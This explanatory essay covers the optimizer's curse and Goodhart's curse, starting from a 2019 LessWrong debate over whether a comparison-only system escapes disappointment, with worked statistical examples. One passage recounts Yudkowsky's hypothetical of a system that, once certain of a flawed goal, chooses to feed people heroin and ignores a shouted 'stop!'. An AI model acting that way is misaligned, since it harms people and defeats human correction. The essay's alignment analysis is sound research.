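# Comparing options versus estimating their value: the optimizer's curse and errors in the merit function

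## Can a system that only compares options be disappointed?

The optimizer's curse is that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less than that estimate, even if each estimate taken alone is as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because picking the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated as well as options that are good. In an example that EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it gets 0.85 less than expected, on average.

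The effect interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what humans want, because a capable system may search a very large number of actions for the one with the best estimated result. But a system could instead judge only which of two options is better, without estimating the value of either. In August 2019, two people argued over whether the curse applies to such a system in the comments on Gordon Worley's LessWrong post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019).

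### The 2019 exchange

Worley argued that most proposals for aligning AI with human values will fail if the system optimizes hard enough, because they all optimize something observable that is not quite what people want. He meant methods in which a system infers human values from human behavior. He also included methods such as debate, in which a person watches AI systems and prefers the ones that seem to do what the person wants, though he said careful design might save these. He based his argument on the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what matters once people optimize for the measure.

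A commenter accepted Goodhart's law and asked what the optimizer's curse added to it. A choice can turn out to be worth less than the system expected and still be the best one available. The commenter saw no reason to mind if an AI system expected a spectacular utopia and brought about an ordinary one.

Worley answered that people cannot check directly whether a choice achieves what they want, so they can only go by an estimate. The estimate contains errors, and choosing the option with the highest estimate means choosing partly by those errors. Each choice also starts from where the previous one ended, so he expected the shortfalls to compound. Since most real choices involve several things people care about, he thought the available trade-offs could deteriorate until everyone was worse off than if nobody had started optimizing.

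The commenter thought this amounted to saying that imperfect information leads to imperfect choices. In their view, an estimate is for ranking options. A system that overestimates every option by the same amount still ranks them in the same order and makes the same choice.

The commenter then imagined a "comparative AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Given two choices and a merit function U, the rule for judging how good an option is, it predicts which choice is better by U without estimating how good either one is. It gives the same output, that the second choice is better, whether the first is wonderful and the second even better or the first is awful and the second merely so-so. The system is superintelligent, but its predictions are sometimes wrong. A plainer name for such a machine is "comparison-only system". The ordinary kind, which gives each option a number and picks the highest,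 can be called a "value-estimating system".

The commenter made four claims about the comparison-only system:

1. It cannot be systematically disappointed, because it never forms a belief about how well its choice will turn out.
2. Taking its top-ranked option is the best thing to do in expectation, as measured by U. Noise will sometimes put the wrong option on top, but the runner-up will turn out to be the better one less often than chance.
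3. It acts exactly as a value-estimating system would. The commenter pictured the two side by side on a shop shelf and had no strong opinion about which to buy, since both would invest the money in the same stocks and give the same advice.
4. It is just as exposed to a wrong U as the value-estimating system, and for the same reason.

Worley conceded that, "on technical grounds", there can be no Goodhart's curse without a measure. But he was "pretty sure" that something like it still occurs when a system only has an ordering of the options, and he believed that others thought so too. He knew of no formal proof, or of anyone who had tried to show it. Earlier in the thread he had made a stronger claim, that the optimizer's curse occurs wherever there is preferential choice, which would include a system that only compares options.

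### Two kinds of error, and two ways to fall short

Simpler systems of both kinds exist. A reward model estimates values, since it is trained to score the outputs of an AI system. A judge, often a language model, only compares two answers and names the better one.

A hotel booking can illustrate the distinctions needed to follow the argument between Worley and the commenter. A couple wants a restful week by the sea and asks a booking program to choose the hotel. They tell it that the best hotel is the one with the highest guest rating out of ten, averaged over everyone who has stayed there. That rule is the merit function, U. The restful week they actually want is the target, T.

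The program has only a dozen reviews for each hotel. The Harbor Hotel's reviews average 9.2. If every past guest had left a rating, the average would be 8.4, which is the Harbor's true merit under U. The difference of 0.8 is estimation error, or noise, and more reviews would shrink it.

Specification error is the difference between U and T. Guests give points for a lively bar and a generous breakfast, and the couple wants sleep. Suppose that on the same ten-point scale a week at the Harbor is worth 6.0 to them. The specification error for this hotel is then 8.4 minus 6.0, or 2.4, and no quantity of reviews will reduce it, because the reviews are answers to a different question. The two errors add up:

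estimated merit − value by the target = estimation error + specification error

which for the Harbor is 9.2 − 6.0 = 0.8 + 2.4.

Now suppose the program books the Harbor because its estimate of 9.2 is the highest in town. Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value. The Harbor's true value under U is 8.4, so the disappointment is 9.2 − 8.4 = 0.8. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. If the best hotel under U is the Orchard, with a true value of 8.9, the regret is 8.9 − 8.4 = 0.5.

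Disappointment and regret can each occur without the other. If no hotel in town were truly better than 8.4, the couple's disappointment would still be 0.8 but their regret would be zero, because the program would have made the best possible choice and overestimated it. If the dozen reviews had put the Harbor at exactly 8.4 and the Orchard, unluckily, at 8.1, the program would have chosen the Harbor, with no disappointment and a regret of 0.5. The example also illustrates the commenter's remark about uniform optimism, since adding one point to every estimate would raise the disappointment by one point without changing the choice or the regret.

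A comparison-only program would report only that the Harbor is better than the Orchard. It would not give the estimate of 9.2, so there would be nothing from which to subtract the actual value of 8.4. The regret would still be 0.5, because regret depends only on the hotels' true values and which one the program picked.

Regret also depends on whose standard is used to measure it. With ten thousand reviews for each hotel, the program would choose the Orchard, and regret measured by U would fall to zero. But suppose the couple came for sleep, and the Orchard holds dances under the bedroom windows. They would have slept well at a plain guesthouse up the hill, which most guests rate as dull. Their regret measured by T may then be larger than it was at the Harbor.

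There is an obvious way to be less credulous about the 9.2. Hotels in this town average 8.0, and a careful reader of a dozen reviews would bear that in mind. The posterior mean is the expected true value of an option once its noisy estimate has been combined with such prior knowledge. When true merits and errors both follow a normal distribution, it is

prior mean + [variance of true merits ÷ (variance of true merits + variance of errors)] × (estimate − prior mean).

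If true merits vary from hotel to hotel as much as the errors do, the fraction is one half and the posterior mean for the Harbor is 8.0 + ½ × 1.2 = 8.6, much closer to the truth than 9.2. The correction is only as good as the prior knowledge behind it. Worley objected in his post that people often know too little about the distributions to make the adjustment properly, and that a faulty adjustment moves the distortion into the correction without removing it.

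The size of the worst errors depends on the tails of the error distribution. Suppose the typical error in a hotel's average is 0.4 points. If the errors are normally distributed, fewer than one hotel in a million will have an error of two points or more, five times the typical size. But if one hotel in a hundred buys fake reviews, errors that large become much more common, and the program will tend to find those hotels because it looks for the highest average. Errors are called heavy-tailed when extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution.

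The argument about tails has also been applied to wrong merit functions, though it is less clear that it fits there. In an exchange under *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a LessWrong post, one participant treated a flawed measure as true value plus an error term and pointed out that unlimited selection on the measure still yields unlimited true value if true value has the heavier tails. Another participant objected that this setup suggests some of the true value is present everywhere in the measure, merely disturbed, whereas in a real misspecification it might be "washed out entirely". We can always subtract T from U and call the result an error, as in the hotel example, but that result need not behave like random noise, so a theorem about noise may have little bearing on a rule that rewards the wrong thing.

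### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where a rat extermination program paid a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed and supply more. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern as overoptimization, in which people use a metric that can improve a system, but push it so far that further optimization does no good or does harm. The paper distinguishes several ways this can happen.

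Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, and wanted to show that it can happen without the kind of cheating seen in Hanoi. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, the main statement of the idea, argues that a powerful system that neutrally optimizes a proxy for what people value will tend to seek out the places where the proxy is higher than the real value. The system needs no ill will, or even any information about what people really value. It looks for very high scores, which are unusually common where the scoring rule has a mistake in it. A stronger system searches more possibilities, so it has more chances to find small mistakes that a weaker one would never have reached.

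Yudkowsky makes the same three-way distinction as the hotel example, though he uses the letters differently: the true values of the people concerned, the formal target they gave the system, and the system's current estimate of that target. As the system learns more, its estimate converges on the formal target, and the part of the curse caused by bad estimates tends to go away. Any gap between the formal target and the true values remains. In his example, a system's designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats human behavior as evidence about its goal, and a shouted warning affects what it does. Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that the option that scores highest under the definition is to feed people heroin. A shout of "stop!" no longer affects it, because it has no remaining uncertainty about its goal.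 The definition was wrong from the start, but the system had avoided the worst consequences because it knew too little about brains.

Much of the disagreement in the 2019 exchange comes from this distinction. Worley used "error" to mean the whole difference between an option's measured value and what people want. The commenter applied the optimizer's curse only to estimation error and attributed the rest to Goodhart's law, by which they meant giving the system the wrong U.

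Yudkowsky and Worley also make somewhat different claims about Goodhart's curse. Yudkowsky claims that the search turns up options whose scores exceed their real worth. Worley concludes that even weak attempts to optimize for a measure make missing the target more likely. Worley's claim is stronger, because the gap between score and real worth can widen while the real worth of the chosen option keeps rising. Another commenter under Worley's post made a similar point about the optimizer's curse. The commenter argued that when some options really are better than others, a person who optimizes will be disappointed but will still do better on average than a person who optimizes less, given fairly weak assumptions about the errors. Yudkowsky wrote in Arbital that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

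Worley never spelled out what "something like" the curse would be for a system that has no estimates. It could hardly be disappointment as defined above, which requires an estimate. One possibility is that an option that comes out on top after many fallible comparisons probably does so partly because some of them were wrong in its favor, even though nobody assigned it a value. Another is that searching harder by comparison finds the options on which U and T disagree most, just as searching harder by score would.

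## How picking the highest estimate produces disappointment

Smith and Winkler wrote *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate what each of a client's options is worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They defined an option's true value as the figure that analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study produces noisier estimates but costs less, perhaps $50,000 where a complete analysis would cost millions.

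The curse provably occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that repeated studies of one option would average out to its true value.

### The proof

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. Here, "the chosen option" means the option with the highest estimate, and "the best option" means the one with the highest true value. They may be the same.

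1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because it is the highest of them all.
2. The chosen option's true value is at most the best option's true value, because nothing is truly better than the best.
3. An option's error is its estimate minus its true value. It follows from the two previous steps that the chosen option's error is at least as large as the best option's error.
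4. The best option's error averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and luck plays no part in deciding which option is truly best.

The disappointment is the chosen option's error, so it averages zero or more. The hotel example illustrates the third step. The Harbor won with an estimate of 9.2, so the Orchard's estimate was at most 9.2. The Orchard's true value was 8.9, so its error was at most 0.3, while the Harbor's was 0.8.

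The argument in the fourth step would fail for the chosen option, because luck affects which option gets chosen. The average disappointment is above zero unless the best option always has the highest estimate, in which case it is exactly zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, equally large for every option or independent of each other.

### How large the disappointment is

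The size of the expected disappointment, which the proof does not give, depends on the number of options and on how much they really differ. Smith and Winkler's figure of 0.85 was for three equally good options. They also calculated 0.56 standard deviations of the estimates for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The disappointment grows because a larger set is more likely to contain a large overestimate, but each added option makes less difference than the one before. A textbook passage in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two standard deviations for thirty options.

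Regret is zero in all these cases because the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler then simulated a choice among three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. Their paper printed the wrong disappointment figures for this case because of an error in the simulation. A reader, Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants, noticed the error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in a correction. The old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

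| Distance between neighboring true values | Disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.06 to 0.12 |

Choosing the middle option gives a regret of one step and choosing the worst gives two, so the average in the regret column must lie between one and two times the chance of a wrong choice.

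The correction matters because the old figures made the curse seem to almost vanish once options differ noticeably. At a distance of 1.0, the client picks the best option 73 percent of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, more than twice the printed figure. As the options move apart, disappointment falls throughout the table, while regret rises from zero as wrong choices become worse, then falls as they become rare.

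### A hundred options

A larger example lets us directly compare a value-estimating system with a comparison-only system. Suppose there are a hundred options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The system gets one estimate of each value. The estimation errors follow the same distribution and are independent of each other and of the true values.

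*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the average gap between the highest and lowest of a hundred draws from such a distribution. By symmetry, the highest draw averages half of that, or 2.51, so the best option available has an average true value of 2.51.

The estimates are more spread out than the true values because each is a true value plus an error. The variances of the true values and the errors add up to 2, so the standard deviation of the estimates is √2, or about 1.41. The highest estimate therefore averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55.

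Only part of that 3.55 is real. True values and errors vary equally here, so an estimate that is far above zero owes, on average, half of its height to merit and half to luck. The chosen option's true value therefore averages 1.77. The results are:

- disappointment: 3.55 (the winner's estimate) minus 1.77 (its true value), which is 1.77 before rounding;
- regret: 2.51 (the best true value available) minus 1.77, which is 0.74, or 0.73 if the rounding comes last.

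It is a coincidence of the equal variances that the disappointment and the winner's true value are the same number.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two quantities in a study of experiments in which a company tries several treatments and deploys the one with the best average result. They show that

disappointment = (winner's estimate − best available true value) + regret.

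In the example, the disappointment of 1.77 is the sum of 1.04 and 0.73. The 1.04 is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. The remaining 0.73 is a real loss, because the system passed over a better option. Berman and colleagues point out that regret depends only on which option someone selects, not on its estimate.

A comparison-only system given the same hundred noisy readings reports only which of two options is better. It can find its top option in ninety-nine comparisons by matching each winner against the next option. That option has the highest reading, so it is the same one the value-estimating system chose. Its true value again averages 1.77, and the regret averages 0.73. Because the comparison-only system reports no estimate to match the other system's 3.55, there is no disappointment to calculate unless someone attaches another number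 to the winner, such as its win rate.

This supports the commenter's claim that a comparison-only system cannot be systematically disappointed. That advantage is limited, though, because noise lowers the true value of each system's choice by 0.73, whether or not the system states an estimate.

With more options, the client is more disappointed on average but also ends up with a better option. If there were ten options instead of a hundred, the disappointment and the true value of the winner would both average 1.09. Going from ten to a hundred adds about 0.68 to each. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, where he writes that the curse is that a naive estimate of the decisions' value is too optimistic, "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions".

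Gelman had studied a related problem in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu on decision trees, which map out a series of uncertain events and the decisions that follow them. If an analyst picks whichever of two options has the higher estimate at each decision point, then averages the estimates to value the whole tree, the result is systematically too high. Averaging over many decisions does not help, because the selection biases every estimate upward. Worley expected shortfalls to compound from one choice to the next, but overestimates that persist across many decisions do not by themselves make each decision worse than the last.

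### Shrinking the estimates

A system can avoid disappointment and still estimate values. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, in which the system chooses the option with the highest posterior mean instead of the highest raw estimate.

In the example of a hundred options, the prior mean is zero and true values vary as much as errors do, so the correction is to halve every estimate. The winner's 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is what it will turn out to be worth on average. The expected disappointment is now zero. Halving a list of numbers leaves their order unchanged, so the system chooses the same option as before and has the same regret of 0.73. (When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the order.)

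| System | Forecast for its choice | True value | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes estimates at face value | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Halves every estimate | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Only compares | none | 1.77 | undefined | 0.73 |

These shrunken estimates avoid the disappointment that unbiased ones lead to. An estimate is unbiased if repeated studies of an option would average out at its true value. But a person making a decision knows the estimate and has to infer the true value. In this example, options with an estimate of 3.55 have an average true value of 1.77, because moderately good options with lucky estimates are much more common than outstanding ones with accurate estimates. The posterior mean already allows for this. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean adds no bias, because the choice depends only on the estimates, which the posterior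 mean already takes into account.

In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, which should suffer from the same problem. The objection has some force if the prior or the account of the noise is wrong, but when both are correct, the adjusted estimates do not have this problem.

Suppose the analyst thinks the true values of the hundred options are twice as spread out as they really are, with a standard deviation of 2. Under the formula for the posterior mean, the analyst then multiplies each estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5. The forecast for the winner is 2.84, and the disappointment is 1.06. An analyst who thinks the true values are only half as spread out as they are will multiply by 0.2, forecast 0.71 and be pleasantly surprised by 1.06. Both still choose the same option as an analyst with the correct prior,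 so in this example a bad prior harms only the forecast.

In practice, it can be hard to know where to get the prior, a problem Worley also raised. Ben-Haim raises it about Smith and Winkler's remedy and explores an alternative that doesn't use probabilities. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and looks for the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still meet that minimum.

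A company that runs thousands of similar experiments has an advantage because it can estimate the prior from its own past results. But in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when the same data are used to select the winner and evaluate it. They propose adjusting the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

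Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations, including ones that do not use a prior, and found that none was best for every purpose. Some made the average forecast more accurate but individual forecasts more variable. They recommend the uncorrected estimates for keeping regret low, which use all of the data to find the winner.

### Errors that all options share

The examples so far assume that each option has its own independent error. In practice, some errors are common to all the options. Smith and Winkler mention a company comparing ways to develop an oil field. All of its estimates rely on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground, so if that guess is too high, every plan will look too good.

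An example with two options that are truly worth the same shows how the disappointment depends on whether the errors in the estimates are independent. Each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the client picks an estimate that is too high. In the remaining quarter of cases, both estimates are too low, so the client picks one that is too low. The average disappointment is ¾ − ¼, or half a point. If the two errors are always identical, the chosen estimate is too high half of the time and too low half of the time, so the average disappointment is zero.

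The optimizer's curse arises from errors that can lift one option's estimate above another's. A shared error can't do this, because it moves every estimate by the same amount. It can still cause a large disappointment on a particular occasion, such as when the field turns out to be nearly dry. But if the guesses about oil are right on average, the good and bad surprises cancel out over many decisions. If they are consistently too high, the company will be disappointed on average, but that disappointment comes from its optimism about oil and would happen even if it had only one plan to evaluate. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions make the curse stronger, because one option is likely to look too good when the other looks too bad.

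Regret also falls when the options share part of their error. If half of the error variance in the example of a hundred options came from one error common to all the options, the average disappointment would fall from 1.77 to 1.02 and the average regret from 0.73 to 0.46. The error in each estimate would be as large as before, but less of it would affect the ranking of the options.

### When the model itself is wrong

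Smith and Winkler's proof assumes unbiased estimates. Many real estimates come from a statistical model fitted to past data, and the model may be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies what happens when someone searches such a model for the best decision. "Winner's curse" is the older name for a similar effect in auctions, and many writers now also use it for the optimizer's curse.

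The paper examines a common procedure in which researchers fit a model that predicts the outcome of each possible decision, use a computer to find the decisions with the best predicted outcomes, and report the improvement predicted by the same model or another one. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that chose decisions from an estimated model and claimed an improvement. Of these, 53 evaluated the improvement with a model of this kind, and 35 of the 53 used the same model to choose the decisions and to evaluate them.

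A standard precaution is to split the data, choose an option using a model fitted to one part, and evaluate it using a model fitted to the other. This helps against random noise because an option overestimated by chance in one part is unlikely to be overestimated as much in the other. Researchers also defend their results by showing that the model predicts unseen data accurately. But Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the data are split and the model is accurate, yet the estimated benefit does not exist.

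In one example, an analyst has to choose a treatment level between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to 100 at level 0.99, then falls in a straight line to zero at level 1. The analyst has unlimited noise-free data, spread evenly over all levels, and fits a single straight line that starts at zero. The fit is good, with a typical error of less than six points, because the line is far off only between 0.99 and 1. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst chooses level 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data makes no difference, since both halves produce the same line.

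The disappointment is 99.5, and the regret is 100. A comparison-only system that judged treatment levels by the same line would also choose level 1, so the patient would be no better off, even though the system would not have predicted a benefit of 99.5. Statisticians call this "misspecification", but it differs from specification error in the sense of a wrong merit function, because the benefit is the right thing to maximize and the analyst has estimated it badly. The analyst could solve the problem with a better model, but not with more data of the same kind.

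A more flexible model, the obvious remedy, can create the same problem because it needs regularization, which pulls estimates toward simpler patterns to avoid fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues show this with an example in which refugees can go to location A or location B. A personal characteristic affects a refugee's outcome equally in both places, but nearly everyone in the past went to B. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether the characteristic matters everywhere or only in B, and a regularized model splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts a gain from sending people with high values of the characteristic to B and people with low values to A. This gain does not exist, but a model fitted to fresh data will predict it again.

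They also tested the procedure on a simulation of refugee resettlement in the United States, with 43 locations and 33,000 past cases. They designed the simulation so that no assignment of refugees could raise the overall employment rate. The model-based method still estimated gains of around 60 percent, similar to the 22 to 75 percent claimed in published studies of refugee matching.

The simulation shows that this way of evaluating assignment policies can produce a large estimated gain where there is none. Bastani and colleagues say it does not prove the published policies ineffective. A safer method, inverse probability weighting, uses the actual outcomes of past refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to placements that were unlikely. It is unbiased when the placement probabilities are known and the policy is chosen using separate data,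 but with 43 locations, few past placements match the new policy's, so the estimates are very noisy.

After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who ran one of the original studies, evaluated their policy again. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), they used inverse probability weighting and several variants that combine it with a model. They report that the gains were consistent in size across all the methods and statistically significant in most cases.

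## When the top-ranked option is the best bet

In the 2019 exchange, the commenter claimed that a system that only compares options always maximizes expected U by taking its top-ranked option. The claim holds when the evidence about every option is equally reliable and has normally distributed errors. It can fail if either condition is not met.

### Equally reliable signals

A system that compares options needs some evidence, or signal, about each one, even if it never turns that evidence into a number. In the simplest case, each option's signal y is its true merit θ plus normal noise, with the same variance σ² for every option. The options also share a prior because they all come from the same population.

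The question is whether a higher signal always means a higher posterior mean. It does, for a prior of any shape:

1. Bayes' rule gives each possible true merit θ a weight equal to its prior probability times exp(−(y − θ)²/2σ²), the likelihood of the signal.
2. After expanding the square, the only factor that contains both y and θ is exp(yθ/σ²).
3. If the signal rises by a small amount d, the weight on each θ grows by a factor of exp(dθ/σ²). High values of θ therefore gain weight relative to low ones.
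4. Once the weights again add up to one, the average of θ has risen by d × Var(θ given y)/σ².

The posterior mean therefore rises with the signal at the rate

(variance of the true merit given the signal) ÷ (variance of the noise).

The posterior mean never falls as the estimate rises, because a variance cannot be negative. In the example of a hundred options, the variance of the true value given the estimate is 1/2 and the noise variance is 1, so each extra point in the estimate adds half a point to the posterior mean.

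With other priors, the posterior mean may not be linear in the signal. Suppose every option is worth either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the noise variance is 1. A signal of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.76, a signal of 2 gives 0.96 and a signal of 3 gives 0.995. The posterior mean flattens out but keeps rising, so the option with the highest signal is still the best bet.

Gu and Koenker (2023), in *Invidious Comparisons*, describe a 1950 result by the statistician Bahadur that requires no prior. For several normal populations with a common variance, picking the population with the highest sample mean minimizes expected regret among rules that treat all the populations alike, whatever the true means are. Some procedures first test whether the differences are statistically significant and, if they are not, divide the choice among several populations. Bahadur showed that dividing the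 choice this way only lowers the expected value.

The best bet may still be unlikely to be the best option. In the example of a hundred options, the two highest estimates are about half a point apart on average, so their posterior means differ by only a quarter of a point. The runner-up is truly better than the top-ranked option about 40 percent of the time, which agrees with the commenter's remark that it wins less often than chance, but not by much. Gu and Koenker calculate that when merit and noise vary equally, slightly more than half of the options selected as the top tenth do not belong there. Even when merit varies five times as much as noise, about three in ten do not belong. No other way of ranking the same signals would do better.

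The general condition for ranking by signals is the monotone likelihood ratio property. For any two possible true merits, the likelihood ratio is the probability of a signal under the higher merit divided by its probability under the lower one. The property holds if this ratio never falls as the signal rises, whichever two merits are compared. A higher signal then never lowers the posterior mean, whatever the prior. If the ratio falls somewhere for some pair of merits, a higher signal can lower the posterior mean, for instance when those two merits are the only ones possible.

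### When a higher signal is worse news

Heavy-tailed noise can violate this condition even if every signal is equally reliable. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, study firms whose performance is the sum of skill and luck. Skill is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, luck follows a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has very heavy tails.

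The chance that a firm is skilled, given by the formula for that distribution, peaks at 72 percent for a performance of 1.6. It falls to 67 percent at 3 and 55 percent at 10. Any firm needs enormous luck to reach 10. A skilled firm needs luck of 9 and an unskilled firm needs luck of 10, but under this distribution 9 is not much more likely than 10, so the performance provides almost no evidence about skill. A firm at 2 is a better choice than a firm at 10 because it is more likely to be skilled.

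Denrell and colleagues simulated an industry of 50 such firms. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth, and the survivors kept their initial luck. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed, but when luck was heavy-tailed, it rose at first and then fell back to nearly its starting level of one half. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

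The decline disappeared when each firm drew new luck in every period. Surviving then meant passing many separate tests, which few unskilled firms could do. This implies that repeating a comparison is much more useful if the errors are new each time than if the same error returns. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that tails also matter when the error is a gap between a goal and its measure.

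### Signals of unequal reliability

Even with normal noise, the top-ranked option can be the wrong choice if some signals are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example in which correcting the estimates changes the decision. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. The first box has a very accurate label of 50. The other nine have very noisy labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but the nine noisy boxes each hold 45 coins, so the first box is the better choice.

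To calculate the correction with normal distributions, suppose boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. One box has an estimate of 50 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and another has an estimate of 60 with a noise standard deviation of 10.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of noise | Share of the gap from 45 to keep | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 25 ÷ (25 + 1) = 0.96 | 49.8 |
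| 60 | 10 | 25 ÷ (25 + 100) = 0.20 | 48.0 |

The order reverses. The noisy box would need an estimate above 69 to become the better bet.

This correction does not always favor the more reliable option. If the accurate label read 40 and the noisy one read 35, the posterior means would be 40.2 and 43.0. The noisy box would be the better bet because we would have less reason to believe its bad score.

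Choosing the box with the higher raw estimate is still better than choosing at random. Over many pairs of boxes like these, one with accurate labels and one with noisy labels, it yields 46.6 coins on average, compared with 45 for a random choice. Choosing the higher posterior mean, which accounts for the labels' reliability, yields 47.1. Always choosing the fuller box would yield 47.8, so accounting for reliability cuts the average regret from 1.2 coins to 0.7.

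The problem can get worse as the list of options grows. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which competing firms differ in their average performance and in how much their performance varies. With enough competitors, the top performer is likely to be the firm whose performance varies most, whatever its average. Similarly, a longer list of options makes it more likely that one of the noisiest will have the highest raw signal.

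Gu and Koenker study how to select from a large group under these conditions. They show that the cutoff for selection should depend on the precision of each measurement, so an option can deserve selection while another with a higher measurement does not. They also find that ranking by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the probability of belonging to the top group when all measurements are equally precise, but the orders can differ when precision varies. In that case, ranking by posterior mean is still right for getting the highest expected merit from a single choice, but not always for finding as many members of the top group as possible.

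In one example, 5 percent of the options have a true value of 5, and the rest have a value of 0.5 or −1. The goal is to find the options worth 5 while keeping mistakes to 10 percent of the selections. Ranking by the probability that an option is worth more than zero finds 39 percent of the options worth 5. Ranking by the probability that an option belongs to the top 5 percent finds 69 percent. The first method does worse because it ranks options with modest results and little noise too high. Such results are good evidence that an option is worth more than zero, but also that it is not in the top 5 percent.

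Gu and Koenker showed the harm of a similar mistake in a simulation based on data about Los Angeles teachers, where they tried to identify the least effective 1 percent from noisy measures of performance. They found 70 percent of these teachers by ranking raw scores and 73 percent by ranking scores with a standard Bayesian correction. They found only 37 percent by ranking on statistical significance, so this way of allowing for reliability did much worse than ignoring it.

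Gu and Koenker also found only a small gain from allowing for reliability correctly when they ranked 3,230 American dialysis centers by patient mortality. They tried to pick the 4 percent of centers with the lowest mortality, and estimated that 61 percent of those chosen by raw results did not belong in the group, compared with 59 percent under their preferred method. Most of the errors came from noise that no ranking method could remove. The official rating system gives its top grade to 22 percent of centers, or 711 of those in the study. When Gu and Koenker required that no more than a fifth of the selected centers be mistakes, only 230 qualified.

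### When nobody knows which signals are unreliable

The labels on the boxes had known levels of noise, but often the only clue that a result is unreliable is that it is extreme. Denrell and Liu (2012) study this situation in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

An example with invented numbers shows how it can arise. Suppose true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Nine-tenths of the estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The other tenth have noise with a standard deviation of 10, and we can't tell which ones they are.

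| Estimate | Chance that it is one of the accurate ones | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.32 |
| 4 | 56% | 1.14 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.35 |

Up to about 3, a higher estimate suggests that the option is better. Beyond that, it mostly suggests that the estimate is unreliable, so an option with an estimate of 3 is a much better bet than one with an estimate of 5.

In Denrell and Liu's model, the unreliability arises because success leads to more success. Liu and Tsay explain that performance depends on merit and on the strength of a reinforcing mechanism, such as word of mouth. The strength of the mechanism varies more between people than merit does. Where reinforcement is strong, a little early luck can grow into enormous success, so the very top performers are mostly people who had both early luck and strong reinforcement. The people just below them have higher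 expected merit.

Liu and Tsay illustrate this with an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 music chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only about 40 to 45, on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. A record label that wanted the best next single would therefore have done better to sign these acts, although the next single is an imperfect test of talent because its chart position also depends on luck and word of mouth.

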